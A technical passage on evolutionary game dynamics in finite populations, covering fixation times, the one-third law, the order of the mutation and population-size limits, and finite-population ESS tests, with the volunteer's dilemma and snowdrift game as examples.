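The test compares final outcomes but not the time taken to reach them. Traulsen and Hauert note that when the replicator equation predicts coexistence, the average time to fixation grows exponentially with the population size and the intensity of selection. The table gives this time for the volunteer's dilemma, starting from an even split, with fitness equal to payoff. A generation is N steps of the Moran process.

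| Population size N | Chance that abstaining takes over | Average generations until one strategy takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.41 | 13 |
| 50 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 840 |
| 100 | 9 × 10⁻¹³ | about 80,000 |
| 200 | 9 × 10⁻²⁷ | about 1 billion |

As the population grows, volunteers become more certain to win but take longer to do so. The waiting time depends mainly on the lower of the two climbs out of the valley. Under weak selection it grows roughly like exp(wN/3). In the table it grows roughly like exp(N/10), because the same payoff difference has less effect when fitnesses are near 3.

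For 100 people, selection needs three generations to correct most of a small deviation from the even split. The even split is therefore the right prediction from a few times that long up to some fraction of 80,000 generations. The chance of leaving the mix is about the same in each generation, however long the population has been near it. After 800 generations, the chance that one strategy has taken over is only about 1%. If people change strategies by imitation and each person reconsiders once a week on average, 80,000 generations is more than 1,500 years.

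When wN is small, there is no period when the replicator equation is a good guide. With 100 people and w = 0.001, selection takes about 1,000 generations to correct a deviation from the equilibrium mix of strategies, but chance alone eliminates one of the strategies after about 70 generations.

The wait can be exponential even in games that fail the compatibility test. Chalub and Souza suggest that exponentially long persistence may not occur in such games, and support this with calculations for two-player games in a population of 100, where mixes near one half last longest. But uneven ends only lower one of the climbs. When w is fixed, the waiting time still grows exponentially as long as both climbs are positive, as the volunteer's dilemma illustrates.

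This also weakens their biological conclusion that stable mixtures of types should be rare except perhaps in populations of intermediate size. They connect their results with Lewontin's paradox, the observation that large populations have much less genetic diversity than a theory without selection predicts. Their analysis does show that in a very large population only one type can win in the end, unless there is a tie. But it doesn't show that this type wins soon, and in these models a larger population keeps its mixture for longer.

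For games with more strategies or several resting states, *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games* bounds how long a large population takes to leave the neighbourhood of an attractor, a state or set of states that nearby populations move towards under the equation. The bounds cover cases with no one-dimensional potential.

### The one-third law

When selection is very weak, the modeller can no longer ask how long a mix of strategies lasts, but can still ask whether selection raises a single mutant's fixation probability above 1/N, its value under neutral drift in a population of size N.

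Two-player coordination games, in which each strategy does best when it is common, follow the *one-third law*. In a large population under weak selection, a single mutant has a better chance of taking over than a neutral mutant if the unstable equilibrium lies below a mutant share of one third. This means that mutants must already do better than residents when they make up a third of the population.

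Gokhale and Traulsen give the version for groups of n players. Let aₖ and bₖ be the payoffs to the mutant and resident strategies when k co-players use the mutant strategy. Selection favours the mutant's takeover if

Σₖ (n − k)(aₖ − bₖ) > 0,

where k runs from 0 to n − 1. The weights fall as k rises because most mutant lineages die out early, so payoffs received while mutants are rare affect more of the attempts. In pairs the weights are 2 and 1, which is equivalent to evaluating the game at a share of one third.

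That shortcut doesn't work in larger groups. If the gains in groups of three are 1, −1 and −0.5, the weighted sum is 3 − 2 − 0.5 = 0.5, so selection favours the mutant. But when mutants make up one third of the population, they earn slightly less than residents.

For a volunteer among abstainers, the weighted sum is 3 × 3 + 2 × (−1) + 1 × (−1) = 6. For an abstainer among volunteers, it is 3 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 1 × (−3) = 2. Both sums are positive, so selection helps either type take over when it starts as a single mutant, as one would expect in a game where each type does better when rare.

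The potential also gives the size of the effect. When wN is small, the fixation probability is approximately 1/N plus w times the weighted sum divided by n(n + 1). This gives 1/N + w/2 for a volunteer and 1/N + w/6 for an abstainer. With 100 people and w = 0.001, the probabilities are 0.0105 and 0.0102, compared with 0.0100 for a neutral mutant.

A mutant with a better chance of taking over can still take longer to do so. A neutral mutant that succeeds takes N(N − 1) steps on average, or about N generations. Gokhale and Traulsen report that under weak selection, a mutant whose advantage varies with its share of the population can take longer than a neutral one, even if it has an advantage in every state. Adding players to the game can increase the delay.

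The one-third law and the stability of a resting point under the replicator equation therefore apply to different regimes. Traulsen, Pacheco and Imhof's *Stochasticity and evolutionary stability* derives the stability concepts for finite and infinite populations from the same Moran process by taking different limits. The predictions of these concepts for a large but finite population can appear to conflict.

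### Large populations or rare mutations

With mutation, the population spends a definite fraction of its time in each state over a long enough period. To get a simple prediction, a modeller can let the population size N go to infinity and the mutation rate go to zero, but the result can depend on which limit comes first.

Sandholm illustrates this with a two-player game based on work by Binmore and Samuelson. The first strategy earns 1 against itself and 2 against the second, while the second earns 3 against the first and 1 against itself. In the mixed equilibrium, two thirds of the population use the second strategy. Players imitate others at a rate proportional to the others' payoffs, and also switch strategies at a small constant rate ε, which represents mutation.

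| Population size N | Mutation rate ε | Where the population spends its time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | Spread widely around a share of 0.64 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | Close to 0.63 |
| 100 | 10⁻⁵ | Mostly around 0.68, but 4.6% of the time entirely on the second strategy |
| 100 | 10⁻⁷ | 83% of the time entirely on the second strategy |

If N goes to infinity first and ε then goes to zero, the population spends all its time at the mixed equilibrium. If ε goes to zero first, it spends all its time on the second strategy, and increasing N afterwards doesn't change this.

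Chance occasionally carries the population from the mix to a uniform state, and only a mutation can bring it back. How much time the population spends near the mix therefore depends on how rare these two events are relative to each other. Increasing the population size N makes departures from the mix exponentially rarer, while reducing the mutation rate makes returns rarer. If N is fixed, a low enough mutation rate can make returns as rare as one likes.

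In the volunteer's dilemma with 100 people and fitness equal to payoff, the mix of volunteers and abstainers lasts about 80,000 generations. Once everyone volunteers, a mutant abstainer has about a one in four chance of becoming established and restoring the mix. The population therefore spends equal time in the mix and with everyone volunteering when about one birth in two million is a mutation. For 200 people, that rate falls to about one in 50 billion, so doubling the population makes the vanishing-mutation prediction relevant only at mutation rates tens of thousands of times lower.

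Sandholm argues that the large-population limit is usually the more relevant one in economics, where people experiment or make mistakes fairly often, but that the choice is less clear in biology, where mutation rates can be very low. The volunteer's dilemma suggests that even the low mutation rates found in biology favour the mix once a well-mixed population reaches a few hundred individuals, if selection is strong. Under weak selection, the population must be larger.

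Fudenberg and colleagues study the other order, with mutation vanishing first. They prove that in any two-strategy game with positive payoffs, including hawk-dove games, the population then spends all its time in states where everyone plays the same strategy. The share of time spent in each state depends on the product R(N − 1) from the fixation formula and on the ratio of the two mutation rates. If both mutations are equally likely, ten people playing the volunteer's dilemma spend 72% of their time all volunteering and 28% all abstaining. Fudenberg and colleagues attribute the lack of mixed populations to the order of the limits, and expect a large population with a fixed small mutation rate to stay near the mixed equilibrium.

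The results for coordination games are more surprising. Suppose that strategy A earns 16 against itself and 8 against B, while B earns 24 against itself and 1 against A. B is both efficient and risk-dominant, yet a large population with vanishing mutation spends nearly all its time playing A. Averaged over all population shares, the logarithm of A's payoff is 2.47 and that of B's is 2.32, because the logarithm gives heavy weight to B's very low payoffs when B is rare. Under the replicator equation, the population settles on A or B depending on its starting shares, so the equation doesn't predict that A is favored in the long run.

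Sandholm proves that the order of the limits doesn't matter in two-strategy games for a broad class of *noisy best response* rules, under which players usually choose the better strategy but sometimes make mistakes. Under imitation, a population of volunteers stays stuck until a mutation introduces abstaining, whereas under a best-response rule, the next person to reconsider will probably abstain because abstaining has a higher payoff.

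The type of mistake can still change the prediction. In one of Sandholm's examples, hunting hare always earns 2 and hunting stag earns 7x², where x is the share of stag hunters. A population of 100 spends nearly all its time hunting hare if all mistakes are equally likely, but nearly all its time hunting stag if mistakes that lose more payoff are less likely.

In *Stochastic Stability and Disagreements between Dynamics* (2022; a counterpart appears in the 2021 dissertation *Essays on the Epistemology of Science*), the philosopher Aydin Mohseni traces these conflicts between the replicator equation and the Moran process to the standard techniques for analysing the two models and to their different idealisations. Mohseni identifies problems in a broad class of games for *stochastic stability*, the method of predicting long-run behaviour by letting noise vanish, and also finds a new domain in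 which the two models agree.

This diagnosis fits the volunteer's dilemma. An infinite population can't lose a strategy by chance, and a population with vanishing mutation can't recover one in any reasonable time. But 100 people with a mutation rate of one in a million lose the mix of strategies about every 80,000 generations and regain it after about 40,000. Neither limit describes them well, so the modeller has to use a finite N and a nonzero mutation rate and calculate the two waiting times.

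## Testing whether a stable strategy stays stable in a finite population

An evolutionarily stable strategy resists rare mutants in an infinite population, but it can fail to do so in a finite one for two reasons. A lone mutant meets only incumbents, while incumbents sometimes meet the mutant, so the two types face different mixes of opponents. Also, a mutant type that does badly when rare can become common enough by chance to do well.

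### Comparing payoffs in a finite population

Schaffer's finite-population ESS deals with the first problem. The definition covers any population size and any number of players per contest, and the classical ESS is the special case of pairwise contests in an infinite population. Schaffer's equilibrium condition requires that no single mutant get a higher payoff than the incumbents, and a stability condition applies when there are several mutants. Schaffer found that in two-player games with two pure strategies, a mixed finite-population ESS resists any number of mutants of one type but may not resist two types that arrive together.

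Applying Schaffer's conditions requires knowing N. Neill wanted a test for populations that are large but of unknown size. A strategy X passes if, for every mutant type A and every fixed number of mutants M, the mutants earn less than the incumbents once the population is large enough. Write u(P, Q) for the payoff to P against Q. The incumbents' lead, multiplied by N − 1, is

(N − M − 1)[u(X, X) − u(A, X)] + (M − 1)[u(X, A) − u(A, A)] + u(X, A) − u(A, X).

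In a large population, the first term determines whether X is stable unless X and A do equally well against X. If they do, that term is zero, and stability requires both u(X, A) ≥ u(A, A) and u(X, A) > u(A, X). The classical definition requires only u(X, A) > u(A, A) in this case.

Every mixed equilibrium has ties, and none passes Neill's test when pure mutants can arise, for the reason given in the section on mixed strategies. Schaffer's mixed strategies avoid this problem because their probabilities change with N, while Neill holds the strategy fixed.

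Neill's test can also be easier to pass than the classical one. In one of Neill's examples, both types earn 2 against X and 3 against A. In an infinite population, neither has an advantage. In a finite one, an X player earns 1/(N − 1) more on average than an A player, however many mutants there are, because she has one more A among her possible opponents.

### Adding the chance of a takeover

These tests assume that the type with the higher payoff always grows. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Evolutionary Stability in Finite Populations*, dropped that assumption for two-player games. They write the payoffs as follows:

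| Payoff to | Against a mutant | Against a resident |
|---|---|---|
| Mutant | a | b |
| Resident | c | d |

The resident strategy is an ESS_N if

(N − 1)b < c + (N − 2)d, and

(N − 2)a + (2N − 1)b < (N + 1)c + (2N − 4)d.

The first condition means that a lone mutant earns less than the residents, so selection opposes invasion. The second means that the mutant's fixation probability is below 1/N, so selection opposes replacement. In this form, the second condition applies to the Moran process under weak selection, and for large N it becomes the one-third law. If there are more than two strategies, the resident strategy must meet both conditions against each of the others.

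In a population of two, both conditions reduce to b < c, so only the payoffs the two strategies earn against each other matter. In a large population, the first condition becomes b < d, the classical requirement. Nowak and colleagues conclude that being an ESS is neither necessary nor sufficient for being an ESS_N in small populations, and necessary but not sufficient in large ones. The volunteer's dilemma shows that an ESS_N need not be an ESS. Abstaining is not an ESS, but it is an ESS_N in a population of three because abstainers earn more than volunteers in every mixed state.

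A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows that an ESS can fail the second condition. Suppose each pair plays ten rounds with the payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and otherwise 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator). Residents always defect, and a mutant plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying her opponent's last move. She earns 9 against a defector, while two defectors earn 10 each, so defection is an ESS. A lone tit-for-tat player does worse than the defectors in a population of any size. But two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each, and under weak selection this is enough to violate the second condition in any population of four or more.

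If the strength of selection stays fixed while N grows, the protection eventually returns, because tit-for-tat players do badly for too long before they become common enough to benefit from one another. A large enough population is therefore safe in a fixed game of this kind, but no population size is safe for every game. Suppose fitness equals payoff, residents earn 10 against each other and nothing against mutants, and a mutant earns 9 against a resident. If mutants earn enough from each other, an amount that rises with N, a single mutant takes over a large population with probability close to 9/19.

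### From three outcomes to eight

For two strategies, A and B, the replicator equation has three generic outcomes: one strategy dominates, the two coexist, or each resists the other when common. In *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004) replace these with four yes-or-no questions: whether a single A can invade a population of Bs, whether a single B can invade a population of As, whether selection favours A replacing B, and whether it favours B replacing A.

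Of the sixteen combinations of answers, only eight are possible:

| Who can invade | Which replacements selection can favour | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | Only by A | 1 |
| Only B | Only by B | 1 |
| Both | Only by A, only by B, or both | 3 |
| Neither | Only by A, only by B, or neither | 3 |

One game can pass through several of these scenarios as the population grows. In an example from Taylor and colleagues, A earns 3.1 against A and 1.02 against B, while B earns 3 against A and 1 against B. A therefore dominates in an infinite population. With fitness equal to payoff in the Moran process, the results are:

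| Population size N | Who can invade | Who can replace the other with help from selection | ESS_N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 21 | B | B | B |
| 22–30 | Neither | B | B |
| 31–50 | Neither | Neither | A and B |
| 51–100 | Neither | A | A |
| 102 or more | A | A | A |

In a population of 101, a lone A earns exactly as much as each B. In populations of up to 30, the only ESS_N is the strategy that the infinite-population model rules out.

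Taylor and colleagues also give exact fixation probabilities for games like Neill's, where a player's payoff depends only on her opponent. With Neill's numbers, a single A replaces the Xs with probability 0.8/N, and a single X replaces the As with probability 1.2/N. The payoff lead shrinks as N grows, but the first probability stays 20% below the neutral value of 1/N and the second stays 20% above it.

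### Conclusions that hold for every selection process

The boundaries for replacement in the table depend on the Moran process. *Extreme Selection Unifies Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite and Infinite Populations* (Della Rossa, Dercole and Vicini, 2017) considers the extreme case in which the fittest strategy always reproduces or attracts the imitators. The three classical outcomes then apply at every population size. In the example, the middle three rows merge into one, because a mutant that starts at a disadvantage never gets a second copy.

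Modellers rarely know the exact process by which a population changes, so Molina and Earn (2018), in *On selection in finite populations*, ask which conclusions hold for all reasonable processes. They define a *selection process* as a Markov process for two types, without mutation, in which the expected number of the fitter type rises at each step and one type eventually takes over. The Moran and Wright–Fisher processes both meet this definition.

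Molina and Earn show that selection opposes a mutant's fixation under every such process only if mutants are never fitter than residents in any mixed state and are less fit in at least one. To prove this, they suppose that mutants are fitter in just one state. They then construct a process with overwhelming selection in states where mutants are fitter and nearly neutral drift where they are less fit, which gives the mutant a fixation probability of at least 1/N. Conversely, a mutant that meets the requirement has a fixation probability below 1/N under any process that can reach a state where it is less fit.

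In a two-player game, the mutants' advantage changes linearly with their number, so a modeller only has to check the population with one mutant and the population with one resident left. In the example from Taylor and colleagues, under every process, B is an ESS_N in populations of up to 21 and A is an ESS_N in populations of 102 or more. Between those sizes, whether A or B is an ESS_N depends on the process.

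### The snowdrift game

Molina and Earn (2021), in *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models*, apply this reasoning to an n-player *snowdrift game*. The image is of travellers stuck behind a snowdrift who each decide how much to shovel. A contribution can be any amount, and each player's payoff is

B(total contribution) − C(own contribution).

Suppose all residents contribute X and a mutant contributes slightly more. In an infinite population, she gains B′(nX) per extra unit and pays C′(X), and the residents' average payoff doesn't change. Neither raising nor lowering the contribution helps if

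B′(nX) = C′(X),

and X then resists small mutations if B″(nX) < C″(X).

In a finite population, residents who share a group with the mutant receive the same extra benefit. As in the linear public goods game, this spite effect multiplies her relative gain by (N − n)/(N − 1), so the condition becomes

[(N − n)/(N − 1)] × B′(nX) = C′(X).

The same factor multiplies B″ in the second condition.

In the paper's main example, groups of five form in a population of 200. The benefit is the square of the total contribution, and a contribution of x costs about 1.0093x² + 2x. The infinite model gives X = 0.2506 and the finite model gives X = 0.2571. The finite value is higher because benefits accelerate, which means players need a larger total contribution before the reduced return covers the marginal cost.

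A contribution of 0.2506 is far from stable in the finite population, even though the gap looks small. A mutant who contributes nothing earns 0.0006 less than the residents in the infinite model, but 0.011 more in a population of 200. This mutant earns more than the residents until the population reaches about 3,900. A mutant who contributes only 0.01 less than the residents earns more than they do until the population reaches about 107,000. Neill allows the required population size to depend on the mutant, and with a continuum of strategies no single size works for all mutants.

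At 0.2571, selection opposes invasion. If a lone mutant's contribution differs from the residents' by z, in either direction, it earns 0.029z² less than they do. But two such mutants earn 0.010z² more than the residents, and a hundred earn 3.9z² more. This happens because m mutants in a group shift its total by mz, which adds m²z² to the squared total, and mutants tend to play in groups that contain more mutants.

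Molina and Earn ran ten million simulations for each mutant strategy and found fixation probabilities above the neutral value of 0.005, so 0.2571 is not an ESS_N. The excess is small for mutants who contribute nearly the same amount as residents. Adding up the mutants' leads over the residents gives a fixation probability of about 0.005 + 1.29z², where z is the difference in contribution, or 0.00513 for a mutant who contributes 0.01 more or less. With ten million runs, the standard error is about 0.00002, just small enough to detect this excess.

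### No population size is safe for every game

Molina and Earn's first main proposition generalises the example. For any population size N and any smaller group size n, there are smooth benefit and cost functions for which selection opposes the invasion of sufficiently similar mutants but favours their fixation. The proposition covers *symmetric birth-death processes*, in which the number of mutants changes by at most one at a time and the odds of a rise or fall depend only on the payoff difference. The Fermi rule gives one such process, and the simulations used its odds with w = 1.

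Molina and Earn's condition is that B″ is positive and C″ exceeds [(N − n)/(N − 1)]B″ by a fraction smaller than 2(n − 1)/N. In the example this fraction must be below 4%, so the game seems to have been chosen to fit its population size. They note that a fixed quadratic game stops meeting the condition as N grows, and they leave open whether such a game has a cooperative ESS_N in very large populations under these processes.

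Adding up the leads settles this, because their condition is sufficient but far from necessary. Very similar mutants have a better than neutral chance whenever they are ahead at about one third of the population, as in the one-third law, and this means

C″(X) < [(2n + 1)/3] × [(N − n)/(N − 1)] × B″(nX).

In the example, the left side is 2.02 and the right side is 7.19. The inequality holds for this game in every population of seven or more, so the game never has a cooperative ESS_N under these processes, although it has a cooperative ESS in the infinite model. How similar the mutants must be depends on N.

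A separate reason to doubt that a real population would be found at 0.2571 is that evolution in small steps leads away from it. If residents contribute slightly more than this, mutants who contribute even more do better, and if residents contribute slightly less, mutants who contribute even less do better. This happens whenever the condition in the first proposition holds, so gradual evolution would not reach any of that proposition's counterexamples.

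### What decides the matter for a fixed game

The second proposition fixes the game and the group size and lets N grow. Except in borderline cases, the finite candidate then approaches the infinite-population ESS. Whether it is stable depends on the sign of

(2n − 1)B″(nX) − C″(X).

If this is negative, the candidate is an ESS_N under every selection process in all sufficiently large populations. If it is positive, then in every sufficiently large population some processes favour the fixation of similar mutants and others oppose it.

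The expression measures the payoff advantage of mutants over the last remaining resident. In a large population, almost every mutant is in a group of n mutants, while the resident is in a group with n − 1 mutants. The squared deviations differ by n² − (n − 1)² = 2n − 1. For a lone mutant among residents, the difference is 1² − 0² = 1, which gives the invasion condition B″ < C″. For small mutations, the payoff advantage is linear in the number of mutants, so if mutants earn less than residents both when there is only one mutant and when there is only one resident, they also earn less at every number in between.

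If benefits decelerate and costs accelerate, B″ is negative and C″ is positive, and the infinite model gives the right answer for large populations. Molina and Earn call this case biologically sensible. Accelerating benefits need more care. For groups of five, the ratio of C″ to B″ at the infinite-population ESS determines what happens in a large population:

| C″/B″ | Fixation probability of very similar mutants | Does gradual evolution lead to the ESS? |
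|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3.67 | Above 1/N under symmetric birth-death processes | No |
| 3.67 to 5 | Below 1/N under those processes, but not under all others | No |
| 5 to 9 | Below 1/N under those processes, but not under all others | Yes |
| Above 9 | Below 1/N under every selection process | Yes |

For group size n, the boundaries for the ratio are (2n + 1)/3, n and 2n − 1. An ESS that attracts a gradually evolving population therefore stays stable in a large enough finite population under the Fermi rule and related rules. Its stability remains in doubt only for ratios between n and 2n − 1 under less familiar processes. Molina and Earn stress that there is no rule of thumb for how large the population must be.

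### Groups that grow with the population

The second proposition doesn't apply if group size grows with population size. Molina and Earn (2024) show that in many snowdrift games, no finite population has a cooperative ESS when groups exceed the critical proportion of the population mentioned earlier, although the infinite model has one. Contributing nothing is then stable, and gradual evolution leads there from any starting point. This result doesn't depend on the selection process, so cooperation appears in these games only because the model assumes an infinite population.

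A simple example shows how a critical proportion can arise. Suppose the first unit contributed is worth 1.25 to each group member and costs 1, and further units are worth less and cost more. The infinite model predicts positive contributions for any group size. In a finite population of N people playing in groups of n, the first unit is advantageous only if 1.25(N − n)/(N − 1) is above 1, so n must be below 0.2N + 0.8. With 100 people, groups of 20 sustain some contributions and groups of 21 sustain none. With 10,000 people, the largest group that sustains contributions has 2,000 members.

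### A test in order

A modeller who has found an ESS in the infinite model can check it in this order:

1. Recompute the candidate for the actual N and n, drawing groups without replacement. If there is no candidate, the infinite-population prediction has no finite counterpart.
2. Compare a lone mutant's payoff with the residents'. If she earns more, selection favours invasion and the strategy is not an ESS_N.
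3. Compare payoffs for every other number of mutants up to N − 1. If the lead is linear in that number, checking N − 1 is enough. If mutants lose at step 2 and are never ahead here, the strategy is an ESS_N under every selection process, and the test ends.
4. Otherwise, choose a selection process that suits the application, calculate the fixation probability and compare it with 1/N. The answer then holds only for that process, and the size of the difference matters as well as its sign.
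5. For continuous strategies, check whether small mutations lead towards the candidate. In the snowdrift game they do if C″ is greater than n[(N − n)/(N − 1)]B″.

The modeller should repeat the test for every rival strategy and, if N is uncertain, over the plausible range of N.

In the volunteer's dilemma with ten people, the infinite-population ESS of volunteering with probability 0.5 fails at step 2, because a lone abstainer earns 0.11 more than the residents. The recomputed candidate is 0.433. When residents volunteer with this probability, a lone mutant with any other probability earns as much as they do, and two to nine mutants of the same type always earn less. Selection therefore opposes fixation under any selection process that lets mutants reach two copies. Because a lone mutant ties with the residents, 0.433 is not strictly an ESS_N, but it is *evolutionarily robust*, a term Molina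 and Earn take from Stewart and Plotkin for strategies that satisfy only the fixation condition.
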